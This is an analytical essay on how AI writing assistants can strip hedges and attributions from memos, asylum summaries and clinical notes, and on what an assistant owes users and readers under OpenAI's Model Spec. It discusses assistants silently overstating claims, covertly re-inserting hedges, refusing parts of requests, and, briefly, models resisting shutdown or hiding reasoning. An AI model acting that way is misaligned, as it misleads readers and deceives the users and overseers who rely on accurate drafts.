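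The British government published a similar dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, drawing on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee. Lord Butler's official review found in 2004 that the dossier left out the assessments' warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The dossier's language may have made readers think the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. It also said that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that analysts thought this referred to battlefield weapons. As in the American paper, leaving out a limit made a claim more alarming without changing how certain it sounded.

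### How readers treat firm and hedged answers

The Iraq case can't show what readers would have done if they had seen the caveats, but experiments can test this on a smaller scale. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people in the US answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real Microsoft Copilot responses, and half of them were wrong.

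The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One saw the answers without hedges. In two others, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The last group had no AI answers. Everyone could also use the internet.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
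|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The group without AI answers shows how often people would have agreed with the AI by chance or through their own research. Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, it was the general hedges that significantly reduced agreement.

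The most relevant result for institutional documents may be how much people checked. For a typical question, 92.9 percent of people without AI answers reported doing their own internet search, compared with 19.1 percent of those who saw unhedged answers. Many people who saw unhedged answers said they had relied on the supplied links, but few appear to have opened them for most questions. One person explained that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, they assumed the answer was right. First-person hedges encouraged more checking. People in the group that saw them did their own search for 34.1 percent of questions with hedged answers and 23.0 percent of questions with unhedged ones.

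In the group with general hedges, accuracy fell from 94.8 percent without a hedge to 83.1 percent with one when the AI was right, but rose from 32.8 to 48.0 percent when the AI was wrong. This comparison was exploratory. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. A hedge that reflects real weakness in the evidence should help readers more, since it would direct them to the claims most worth checking.

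Even when the AI hedged, people did much worse on the questions it got wrong than people who had no AI answers. So preserving a "may" won't ensure that a director checks the memo. Lost hedges are probably more serious at work than in the experiment, because participants could look up the answer, but a director can't search the internet for what the employee's notes said.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) later supported the same conclusion. People overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's own confidence, people became better at judging which answers to believe. The study concerned a model's uncertainty about its own answers, whereas a memo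 needs to convey the uncertainty in its sources, but the reader's problem is similar. A page of fluent reasoning about callbacks could be more persuasive than the employee's single line without containing any more evidence.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

People who write for the public often worry that readers will stop trusting an organisation that admits doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Each text gave a figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain.

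People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or in words. A range reduced their trust in the figure only slightly, if at all, and had little effect on their trust in its source. Words reduced trust more. In one of the experiments, readers on the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article about employment figures, and giving a range again did little harm to trust.

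The result has held up reasonably well. John Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, ran an international survey experiment with 10,519 people during the pandemic. Adding a range to a Covid-19 statistic may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source. Further experiments found similarly small effects for forecasts and for economic and environmental figures.

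A range is supposed to make readers rely less on a single figure, so a small loss of trust in the number isn't necessarily bad. It would be harmful if readers decided the organisation was incompetent, but there was little sign of this in the experiments when it gave a range.

These studies tested official statistics on members of the public, who had no say in the writers' careers. A director might be less forgiving of an employee whose memos are full of ranges. Expressing uncertainty may also affect trust in an AI tool differently. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system again. They rated their intention to do so at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges.

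### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum interviews. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reported that caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent. It found no sign that the summaries made decisions better or worse.

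Specialists in this pilot checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9 percent for being inaccurate or missing information. The finding about decisions therefore comes from caseworkers who never received the summaries the specialists considered worst. The evaluation also reported that 23 percent of users weren't fully confident in the summaries. Campaigners have repeated this figure, usually without mentioning that the survey had only 26 responses, so it represents about six people.

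The Home Office gave its AI tool for summarising interviews to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department's specialists have since checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45, or 22 percent, failed. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, which covered 56 of them, and 30 failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the two results as failure rates of 22 and 15 percent of the whole sample. The lower figure may be closer to the share that two reviewers would agree were unusable.

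Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's investigation, contrasts these rates with the pilot's 9 percent. The two checks used different tests, so the difference may not mean that the summaries got worse. The pilot's specialists looked for inaccurate or missing information. In the later checks, a summary failed if specialists found it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it 2 or less for factual consistency. Even if the Home Office chose the 203 summaries at random, the 22 percent figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July, based on its own estimate of the number of cases.

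None of the published figures shows how often a summary dropped an applicant's doubt. The pilot didn't separate inaccuracies from omissions or count lost hedges, and the later results give only passes and failures. The 45 failures could include any mix of invented facts, confused names, useless summaries and lost uncertainty.

One of the five criteria on the specialists' form is relevance, meaning whether the summary includes the most important facts. According to Illingworth, a poor relevance score can't make a summary fail, so an otherwise useful and consistent summary could pass without the fact on which a claim depends.

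Leaving out an applicant's doubt could do particular harm in this setting, because caseworkers look for contradictions when deciding whether to believe someone. An applicant might say in an interview, "The police came in March, I think, or maybe April." If the summary records only March and a police document has an April date, the applicant's honest uncertainty starts to look like a false statement. A specialist might mark the summary down for consistency or consider March close enough to the transcript.

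The caseworker is supposed to catch such problems. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible, describes the tool as an aid that cannot decide a claim. Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document. But *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a policy briefing whose lead author works for the Open Rights Group, says caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the original. Someone can read both and still miss that the summary dropped an "I think". The pilot summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, which made checking slower.

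Illingworth argues that the summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript, since the pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts. This may be too harsh, because a caseworker returning to a case after several weeks could use the summary to find their bearings and then read the transcript faster but just as carefully. Speed alone can't show whether caseworkers used the summaries this way or as a substitute for the transcript. Caseworkers in the pilot said the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, but people aren't always good judges of what has influenced them.

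Applicants are the people most likely to notice a missing doubt. They can correct the interview record, but they can't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that it has used AI in their case. In March and Simon's terms, the tool absorbs the uncertainty, and the applicant, who is the only person who knows exactly what was uncertain, can't restore it.

### Draft notes at Veterans Affairs

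The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans, has even less information about errors. U.S. Medicine reports that the VA lets staff use two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' health information. Clinicians use them for documentation, among other things.

In January 2026, while still investigating, the VA Office of Inspector General identified a potential risk to patient safety from using chatbots for clinical care and documentation in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was concerned that VA had no formal mechanism to identify, track and resolve such risks.

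The full report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. According to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), the inspector general found that VA had not classed the chatbots as high-impact and did not centrally evaluate clinicians' prompts or the chatbots' responses. This limited its ability to monitor errors.

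These findings concern oversight and don't measure how often the chatbots remove doubt from clinical notes, but they do mean that VA would struggle to find out. If a doctor writes "query heart failure" in rough notes and the chatbot's draft lists heart failure as a diagnosis, the next doctor may treat the patient for it.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues could count the hedges that clinicians added to AI drafts because they had both the draft and the final note. But when a clinician copies text from a general chatbot into a patient's record, the prompt and draft may not be stored with it. An auditor would then have only the finished note and couldn't tell from it whether the clinician ever expressed a doubt.

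### Invented citations are a different fault

The best-known failures of AI in official documents involve sources that don't exist. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government about a system for penalising welfare recipients. The report cited nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

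An invented citation is usually easier to detect than lost uncertainty, because a reader can search for the paper and find that it doesn't exist. Lost uncertainty leaves the citation intact. The Ashby evaluation exists and does report a fall in complaints, so "Callbacks reduce complaints" would pass a check for fake sources. A sentence may also still be too strong after a fake citation is replaced with a real one.

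The two faults can appear in the same document. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that the US government's Make America Healthy Again Commission had cited seven nonexistent studies in a report on children's health. Some of the report's links contained traces of ChatGPT, although the White House blamed formatting problems. NOTUS also contacted researchers whose work was real. One of them, Mariana Figueiro, objected to the report's use of a study of screens and sleep, which it cited as evidence about children although the participants were college students.

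## What the assistant owes the user and the document's readers

An assistant can't sign a memo, lose its job or appear before an inquiry, so asking what it owes someone means asking how its developer should build it to behave. The question is hardest when the user and the reader want different things. The council employee wants a memo that sounds decisive, but the director, who never sees the notes, needs to know that the callback trial covered one office and that finance disputes the result.

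If the employee asks the assistant to make the memo "firm and professional", the assistant could use whatever wording the employee wants, because the memo is the employee's. It could refuse to make any claim stronger than the notes support, for the director's sake. Or it could keep the evidence intact by default and let the employee settle any conflict.

### The draft as the user's own speech

The employee has a strong claim to choose the memo's wording because they will put their name on it, answer the director's questions and take the blame if callbacks fail. Nobody expects a word processor to object when someone deletes "may", and an assistant that puts the word back treats a competent adult as unfit to write their own memo.

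The employee may also know things that aren't in the notes. Perhaps a colleague has since compared Ashby with the other offices, or the director attended the meeting where finance objected. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, acknowledges that an assistant rarely has information about the user's full situation, how they will use the text or what safeguards exist elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had seen only one paragraph of a paper and so wrongly implied that its authors lacked evidence.

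OpenAI argues that if models obeyed only the instructions that fitted their developer's view of what is good for society, the company would end up deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. A company that dictated how cautious every memo must be would have some of that power over how organisations argue and decide.

But these arguments apply only if the employee chose the stronger claim. Someone who asks for a professional tone often hasn't made any decision about the evidence. The student whose "perhaps" disappeared during a grammar correction hadn't decided to sound sure that America was unready for self-driving cars. The user's right to choose their own words is therefore a reason for an assistant not to strengthen a claim unasked.

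When a change is easy to see, sending the draft can reasonably be taken as accepting it, since the employee had the chance to read it. But an employee who remembers the trial as a success may not notice that "may have reduced" has become "reduced", because the new wording reads naturally. The user's authority over the memo is a good reason for the assistant to follow a choice they have made knowingly, but it doesn't justify making the choice for them.

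### Whether ghost-writing removes responsibility

Ghost-writing seems to be a precedent for leaving all the responsibility with the user. When a speechwriter writes "I will cut taxes", the politician who delivers the speech makes the promise, not the speechwriter. In *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles covered by the word "speaker". The animator physically produces the words. The author chooses the words and the sentiments they express. The principal is the person or body whose position the words establish and who is committed to them.

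The employee filled all three roles when writing the notes. The employee is still the memo's principal and sender, but the assistant is now at least partly its author.

Goffman's roles help show what the ghost-writing argument leaves out, although he was describing how talk works and didn't offer a theory of blame. A politician normally knows what position a speech commits them to. If the speechwriter slipped in an extra promise and the politician read it out without noticing, the public would hold the politician to it, but most people would also blame the speechwriter. An assistant that turns a possible effect into an established one similarly makes the employee the principal of a claim they never adopted.

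Whoever writes a document also bears some responsibility for it, and someone else's signature doesn't seem to remove that responsibility entirely. An accountant who knowingly prepares misleading accounts isn't excused because the company's directors signed them. The writer's share is smaller when the person who requested the document knows the facts and insists, and smaller still when the writer couldn't have known that the text would mislead.

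Institutional documents often contain the words of more than one person. When an employee's memo reports that "the Ashby manager says staff prefer callbacks", the employee is responsible for the report and the manager for the opinion. The employee can decide how strongly to recommend callbacks but has no authority to make the manager sound more or less sure than they were.

### What readers can expect

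The director isn't part of the conversation with the assistant, so they can't ask what the notes contained, and they never agreed to give up accuracy for polish. An assistant that has the notes and still writes "The callback system reduces complaints" supplies the sentence that misleads them. People also tend to check firm wording less, as the medical-question experiment found.

The employee might answer that nobody has lied. The philosopher Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) defines a lie, roughly, as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in a setting where they vouch for its truth. By that definition, an employee who believes that callbacks work wouldn't be lying by writing that they do. "Complaints fell after Ashby introduced callbacks" is even harder to call a lie, because it is true.

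Saul argues that careful wording of this kind usually makes no moral difference. In one of her examples, a cook who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy uses peanut oil, then truthfully tells the guest that he put no peanuts in the meal. His accuracy does not excuse him. The employee's motives are far more innocent, but by her argument, anyone defending a memo must still consider what the director will reasonably conclude from it, as well as whether each sentence is true.

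An assistant often can't predict whether a document will mislead its reader. It has the notes, but it doesn't know what the director already knows, what last month's memo said or what will be discussed on Thursday. Almost any selection of facts could mislead somebody. An assistant that objected to every selection would be useless for ordinary persuasive writing, and the employee could easily get around it by deleting "may" by hand.

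Keeping the word is useful even though the employee can easily delete it. An employee who deletes it knows what they have done and can explain it if the director asks. Keeping the word won't stop someone determined to deceive, but it will make accidental deception rarer. To protect readers, the assistant doesn't have to investigate the employee's honesty, and the assistant certainly shouldn't contact the director. At a minimum, it has to avoid strengthening a claim on its own initiative beyond what the material supports.

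### Keeping the evidence by default

A default could largely satisfy both concerns. The assistant could change tone, including vocabulary, sentence order, length and padding such as "virtually". It would keep evidential content, which includes attributions, ranges, limits of scope, dissent and hedges that reflect something in the source. If the requested tone conflicted with that content, the assistant would tell the user.

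For the callback memo, the assistant might write a confident page and add a message below it: "I kept 'may have reduced' because the notes don't compare Ashby with other offices. If you can send that comparison, I'll revise the claim." The message is separate from the memo, so it doesn't clutter what the director reads. The assistant also asks for evidence rather than permission, so an employee who has information missing from the notes can supply it.

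One problem with this default is that people disagree about which wording is tone and which reflects the evidence. The intelligence officer responsible for the impersonal wording of the public paper on Iraq's weapons considered it purely a matter of style. A model will sometimes make the same mistake, but a developer who trains it to be extra careful may make it attach a warning to every draft, and users will soon stop reading the warnings. The assistant can settle many cases by checking each hedge against the source, and it can flag only the changes that might affect what a reader does.

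The charge that the compromise is incoherent is harder to answer. If the director is entitled to know how strong the evidence is, the employee can't waive that right for them, however clearly the employee instructs the assistant. If the director isn't entitled to know, the assistant shouldn't need an instruction.

The best answer is that the director is still entitled to know about the uncertainty, but responsibility for conveying it passes from the assistant to the employee. The assistant knows almost nothing about the director, while the employee can judge what the director already knows and can answer questions later. Once the employee has knowingly decided whether to include the uncertainty, the director can hold the employee accountable for that decision.

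This works only for decisions that belong to the employee, so it doesn't cover how certain the Ashby manager was. It also works badly if nobody will be around to answer questions, as with a record that someone opens ten years later. Whether an instruction is reasonable can therefore depend on the kind of document.

### What OpenAI's rules imply

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The wording discussed here is from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Spec that December and again in August 2026, when it clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". This could matter for drafting, because a request to explain why callbacks worked assumes they did.

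Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Users and developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) can't override the highest-level rules. They can override a user-level rule only with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a guideline, so a request to talk like a pirate implicitly permits swearing. Four rules are relevant to the callback memo.

| Rule | Level | What it implies for the memo |
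|---|---|---|
| Don't mislead the user, the developer or third parties | User | "Make it professional" isn't enough to permit a misleading claim. |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | A request for firm prose could remove the assistant's own doubts. |
| Point out when a request may conflict with the user's goals | Guideline | The assistant can mention a lost doubt, then respect the employee's choice. |
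| Present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion | User | The assistant can argue for callbacks without giving the case against. |

OpenAI explains that defaults such as truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", whereas tone and style can follow implicit cues. In a drafting request, "polished" and "executive-ready" describe a style, so the assistant shouldn't take either word as permission to change "may have reduced" to "reduces". OpenAI also commits to not letting personalisation in ChatGPT override anything above the level of a guideline, so a saved preference for confident writing presumably doesn't allow misleading claims either.

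Whether the assistant needs an explicit instruction to delete "may have" depends, though, on which rule covers the phrase. It does if the deletion would mislead the director, because the honesty rule then applies. If the phrase counts only as an expression of uncertainty, a request for firm prose might be enough.

OpenAI's guideline on uncertainty is mainly about the model's own doubt, when a question goes beyond its knowledge, reasoning or available information. It lists causes such as outdated information and unclear requests, but not a tentative source. The nearest example is about why one company wants to buy another. The assistant should attribute the reason to "reports suggesting" it and mention that neither company has confirmed anything. A careful memo treats the Ashby manager's opinion in much the same way.

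The guideline also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and puts a confident wrong answer at the bottom. This ranking makes sense for a question about the population of Paraguay. Applied to the memo, it would favour "reduces" over "may have reduced" if callbacks work, even though the council has no good evidence that they do.

### Where the honesty rule leaves room for doubt

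The honesty rule covers third parties, which would include the director. But OpenAI describes lying by omission as deliberately withholding information that would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth". The employee wrote the notes and already knows about the two extra staff, so leaving them out of the memo changes only the director's understanding.

Read strictly, the clause on omissions doesn't cover the missing staff. On a broader reading, the general ban on misleading third parties covers them anyway. That reading gives the mention of third parties more effect, but none of the examples under the rule involves a truthful document that misleads someone outside the conversation.

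An explicit instruction can override even a clear case. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, OpenAI approves of Fred replying that it isn't sure. OpenAI says the model should comply "without trying to police the truth", although a developer who uses it to mislead others may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies. An employee who explicitly asked for a misleading memo could presumably get one, and would then be responsible for it. But root-level rules, which nobody can override, cover direct physical harm and breaches of the law, so they could still rule out falsifying a medical chart or a record that the law requires to be accurate.

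OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps a change of factual stance "transparent and legible". For the memo, the change would be transparent to the employee who asked for it, but the director would still see only the finished document.

The guidance on raising concerns is also meant primarily to protect the user. OpenAI wants the assistant to note briefly when a request may work against the user's long-term goals, then respect the user's decision. In one example, a user who plans to quit the next day asks for a resignation letter, and the approved response first points out that quitting could delay buying a home. An assistant could mention a missing caveat for the same reason, since an employee who oversells the trial may later have to explain why callbacks failed at eleven other offices. But a warning given for the employee's sake protects the director only where their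 interests match.

Organisations can fill part of this gap, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. A council that built its own drafting tool could instruct the model to keep attributions and doubts in every official record, and an employee's request couldn't override this. The council is a sensible body to make that rule, since it issues the records and relies on them. But a software company could use the same power to make things worse by telling its memo-writing product never to hedge, and the employee might not know about the instruction.

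In some products, the assistant also can't flag the conflict and let the employee decide, because the developer has asked for only the finished document. Keeping the doubt in the document is then safer, since the employee can easily delete a hedge they see but may not remember one the assistant has left out.

The Spec describes intended behaviour, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present OpenAI's tests of whether its models follow it.

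Microsoft has begun to write similar rules. Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft runs to 37 pages, focuses on human control and will guide model development from 2027. Bishop (2026) notes in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Neither ban would determine what belongs in the callback memo, because a model could show the employee all its reasoning and still produce a page that misleads the director.

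### Four documents about the same trial

How much a doubt about callbacks matters in a document depends on what its readers expect and whose claims it contains.

| Document | What readers expect | What the user can reasonably ask to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy letter | One side's best case | The other side's arguments and most doubts about the writer's own |
| Decision memo | A recommendation and a fair account of the evidence | Doubts that wouldn't affect the decision, or that the director already knows |
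| Justification of a past decision | The reasons that people had at the time | Considerations that played no part in the decision |
| Official record | What people said or found, and how sure they were | The record-keeper's own padding |

A residents' group asks for a letter urging the council to introduce callbacks everywhere. The council knows that campaigners argue one side, and it can ask finance for the other. OpenAI plainly permits this kind of writing. One of its examples is an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, which the assistant should write as asked. In the residents' letter, the assistant can leave out finance's objection and write, "We believe callbacks will cut complaints across the borough."

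It shouldn't claim that the trial proved this. Readers discount a campaigner's opinions, but they have less reason to discount a description of what a study found. Lawyers work under a similar distinction. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* forbid them to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official commentary adds that lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to an opponent, but that a partly true but misleading statement can count as a false one.

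Even a one-sided argument may need to include a fact if readers would find leaving it out grotesque. For example, when a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, OpenAI's approved answer includes the millions of deaths his policies caused.

In a decision memo, the employee can recommend callbacks to the director as firmly as they like. "I recommend callbacks for all eleven remaining offices" expresses their judgment, and a hedge would only make it less clear. But the memo should keep any uncertainty in the finding from Ashby, because the director will use that finding to decide whether the recommendation is sound.

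The assistant can decide which doubts to include in a one-page memo by asking whether the director might choose differently if they knew. The two extra staff could explain the whole fall in complaints, so the director needs to hear about them. If the notes record a spelling mistake on the survey form, the assistant can drop it without checking with the user. OpenAI already uses a version of this test for the model's own doubts, which the assistant should express whenever they would or should influence what the user does. Extending the test from the user to the reader would cover most decision memos.

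Suppose the council has already bought the callback system and an auditor wants to know why. An assistant asked for "the reasons we chose callbacks" will probably look for the best reasons in the file, and it may find the Ashby results. If the council bought the system because its old supplier was closing down, the document would misrepresent the decision even if it described the Ashby results perfectly. Comparing the certainty of each claim with its source would not reveal this problem.

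In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered why the government wanted to add a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question well before the Justice Department requested it, and that his department had prompted the request. The Court concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived and refused to accept it.

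An assistant can produce a contrived reason even when nobody intends to deceive. It should ask what the decision-makers relied on, or tell the user that the arguments in its draft may not be the reasons behind the decision. It should also keep the doubts people had at the time. Buying on weak evidence can be reasonable if the old system is failing and the contract allows the council to cancel after a year. An honest account of that reasoning is easier to defend than a justification based on a finding the auditor can disprove.

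A manager interviews an employee on the phone team about a day when the lines failed, then asks an assistant to tidy the transcript for the official record. The employee said, "I think it went down before noon, but I'm not certain." The manager may find "but I'm not certain" untidy, but the statement is the employee's, and only the employee can say how sure they were. If the record says the lines failed before noon and a log later shows they failed at 12.40, the employee will look careless or dishonest. The asylum applicant who said "in March, I think" faces the same risk, with far more at stake.

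The assistant can still remove repetitions, false starts and the manager's padding, such as "It would appear that the interview commenced at ten." If the employee later confirms the time, the manager can add a dated note to the file. Changing the original answer would hide that the employee had been unsure, which a later reader might need to know.

Records have to be usable, and fifty pages that keep every "I think" are hard to work with. This is a good argument for writing summaries. A summary can leave out a whole answer about the weather that day, but if it includes the time of the failure, it should also say that the time is uncertain.

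### When the user asks to remove the caveats

Now suppose the employee reads the draft memo and replies, "Remove the caveats." The instruction is explicit but ambiguous. The employee may want to cut padding, a disclaimer that appears three times, or a warning the assistant added from its own general knowledge. They may also mean the sentence about the extra staff.

When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI advises the assistant to make a reasonable attempt and state its assumptions, unless a wrong guess would have serious consequences. For the memo, the assistant would cut everything that doesn't reflect the notes, state the decisive doubt once, and tell the employee what doubt remains. It could simply say, "I've taken out the hedging except for the point about extra staff, which could explain the whole fall."

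The Spec doesn't settle whether "remove the caveats" also counts as an explicit instruction to mislead. The company behind Fred intended to keep users from learning something, but an employee who asks for fewer caveats may never have thought about what the director will infer. The assistant can reasonably point out how the change could affect the director's understanding once before treating the instruction as a decision to accept that effect.

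If the employee answers with new evidence, for example that procurement has compared all twelve offices and found the same effect, the assistant can write the firmer claim and attribute it to procurement. It does not need to demand proof. If the employee made up the comparison, they have deceived the assistant as well as the director.

The user may instead explain that the director was at the meeting and knows about the extra staff. That is a good reason to leave the sentence out if only the director will read the memo. It is a weaker reason if the memo will go on to the board, whose members weren't at the meeting, and the assistant can mention this.

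The hardest case is when the employee replies, "I know. Take it out anyway." The assistant should comply if the memo is simply the employee's speech, but refuse if readers come first. OpenAI's rules appear to favour complying once the employee understands the concern.

For an ordinary decision memo, the assistant should probably remove the sentence but decline to write that the trial showed callbacks reduce complaints. Choosing what to include is part of the employee's job, and the director can question them about it. On Saul's argument, the omission could mislead the director as badly as a false sentence would. The practical reason to treat them differently is that the omission may be harmless, depending on what the director already knows about staffing, while the assistant can see that the notes don't establish what caused the fall in complaints.

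Higher stakes would justify a stricter rule. If the memo were about whether a building's fire doors had passed a test, and according to the notes nobody had tested the doors on the top floor, leaving this out could lead to deaths. The assistant should then decline to write a version without it, even if the employee insists. In an official record, the assistant should keep a witness's doubt whatever the stakes, because the user has no right to remove it.

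An assistant that declines to write one sentence can still finish the document, word the disputed claim as firmly as the evidence allows, and tell the user which part of the request it hasn't followed.

If the employee asks the assistant to remove a hedge, the assistant shouldn't secretly keep it or replace it with a subtler one. Doing so would protect the director by deceiving the employee. OpenAI also forbids assistants to pursue goals covertly in ways that affect content, unless someone has explicitly told them to. An employee who discovered this would have to check every later draft for words they hadn't agreed to, just as they would if the assistant had removed hedges without telling them.

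## How to write a firm document that keeps its uncertainty

Most requests for firm prose don't force a choice between the user and the reader, because a memo can make a definite recommendation on the strength of an uncertain finding. Suppose a housing office has tried phoning tenants within a week of a missed rent payment. The manager wants to extend these early calls to the office's other sites and gives an assistant these notes:

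- 84 tenants at Mill Lane took part for six months, from January to June.
- Arrears (unpaid rent) fell by 12 percent compared with the previous six months. The 95 percent interval runs from a 2 percent rise to a 26 percent fall.
- We have no figures from other sites for the same months.
- The rent accounts team thinks April's benefit increase explains part of the fall.
- Extending the calls would cost £100,000. If they work, they should save about £300,000.
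- I'd give them a 60 percent chance of working at the other sites.

The manager asks for one confident page recommending expansion to the housing committee. A 95 percent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 percent of repeated studies. At Mill Lane, the interval includes a large fall, a small fall and no change.

### Three versions of the key paragraph

An assistant that aims only for confidence might write:

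> Early calls reduce rent arrears by 12 percent. The Mill Lane pilot proved the approach, and extending it to every site will save £300,000. The committee should approve the expansion.

This wording turns a result from one site into a general effect of early calls and drops the condition on the saving. The committee learns nothing about the interval or the rent accounts team's objection.

An assistant that aims only for caution might write:

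> Early calls may have helped reduce arrears somewhat, but the findings have several limitations and should be read with caution. Subject to further research, the committee may wish to consider expanding the calls in some form.

This paragraph sounds careful but omits nearly everything the committee needs to weigh, including the size of the fall, the number of tenants and the rival explanation. It also leaves unclear whether the manager wants the expansion.

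A firm and accurate version would be:

> I recommend extending early calls to all our sites, at a cost of £100,000. In a six-month pilot with 84 tenants at Mill Lane, arrears fell by 12 percent, with a plausible range from a 26 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The rent accounts team thinks April's benefit increase explains part of the fall, and we have no comparison with other sites. I put the chance of success elsewhere at about 60 percent. Success would save about £300,000 and failure would cost us the £100,000, so the expansion is worth the risk.

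This version is longer than the overstated one but still fills less than half the page. It opens with an unhedged recommendation and never uses "may". It states each doubt once, with enough detail for the committee to judge how much that doubt matters.

### How an uncertain finding can support a definite recommendation

The recommendation depends on a simple calculation. Assume that the calls save nothing if they fail. The expected gain, meaning the average result over many decisions like this one, is

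0.6 × £300,000 − £100,000 = £80,000.

The office would end up either £200,000 better off or £100,000 worse off. On average, the expansion pays as long as the chance of success is above one in three, since the £100,000 loss is a third of the £300,000 difference between the two outcomes. A committee member who thinks the manager is too optimistic and puts the chance at 40 percent would still expect a gain of £20,000. At 30 percent, the office would lose £10,000 on average. The manager can therefore recommend the expansion without a hedge while being quite unsure that it will work. An office that couldn't absorb a £100,000 loss might reasonably turn down the same bet.

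The 60 percent is the manager's judgment of the chance that calls will save £300,000 at sites where nobody has tried them, and it does not follow from the interval. If every size of change had seemed equally plausible before the pilot, the interval would imply a roughly 95 percent chance that underlying arrears at Mill Lane fell, by any amount and for any reason. If the benefit increase caused that fall, the calls could fail everywhere else.

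Stating the doubt can also lead to a better plan. Suppose the office reviewed the calls after spending £50,000 and stopped if they weren't working. If it could recognise a failure by then, failing would cost half as much, and the expected gain would rise to £100,000 (0.6 × £200,000 − 0.4 × £50,000). A committee that read the overstated version would have little reason to ask for such a review, because it would think the pilot had settled the matter.

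### Likelihood and confidence

Government advisers have had to solve similar problems. The US National Intelligence University lists the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004, Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports "properly caveat" their judgments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's standard now gives analysts seven terms for likelihood, each with a range of percentages. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a similar scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

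| ODNI term | Chance | IPCC term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

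The manager's 60 percent would be "likely" in an American intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in a climate report. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the IPCC's scale with NATO's, where "likely" starts at 60 percent, and the European Food Safety Authority's, where it starts at 66 percent. A housing committee cannot know which scale, if any, a writer had in mind.

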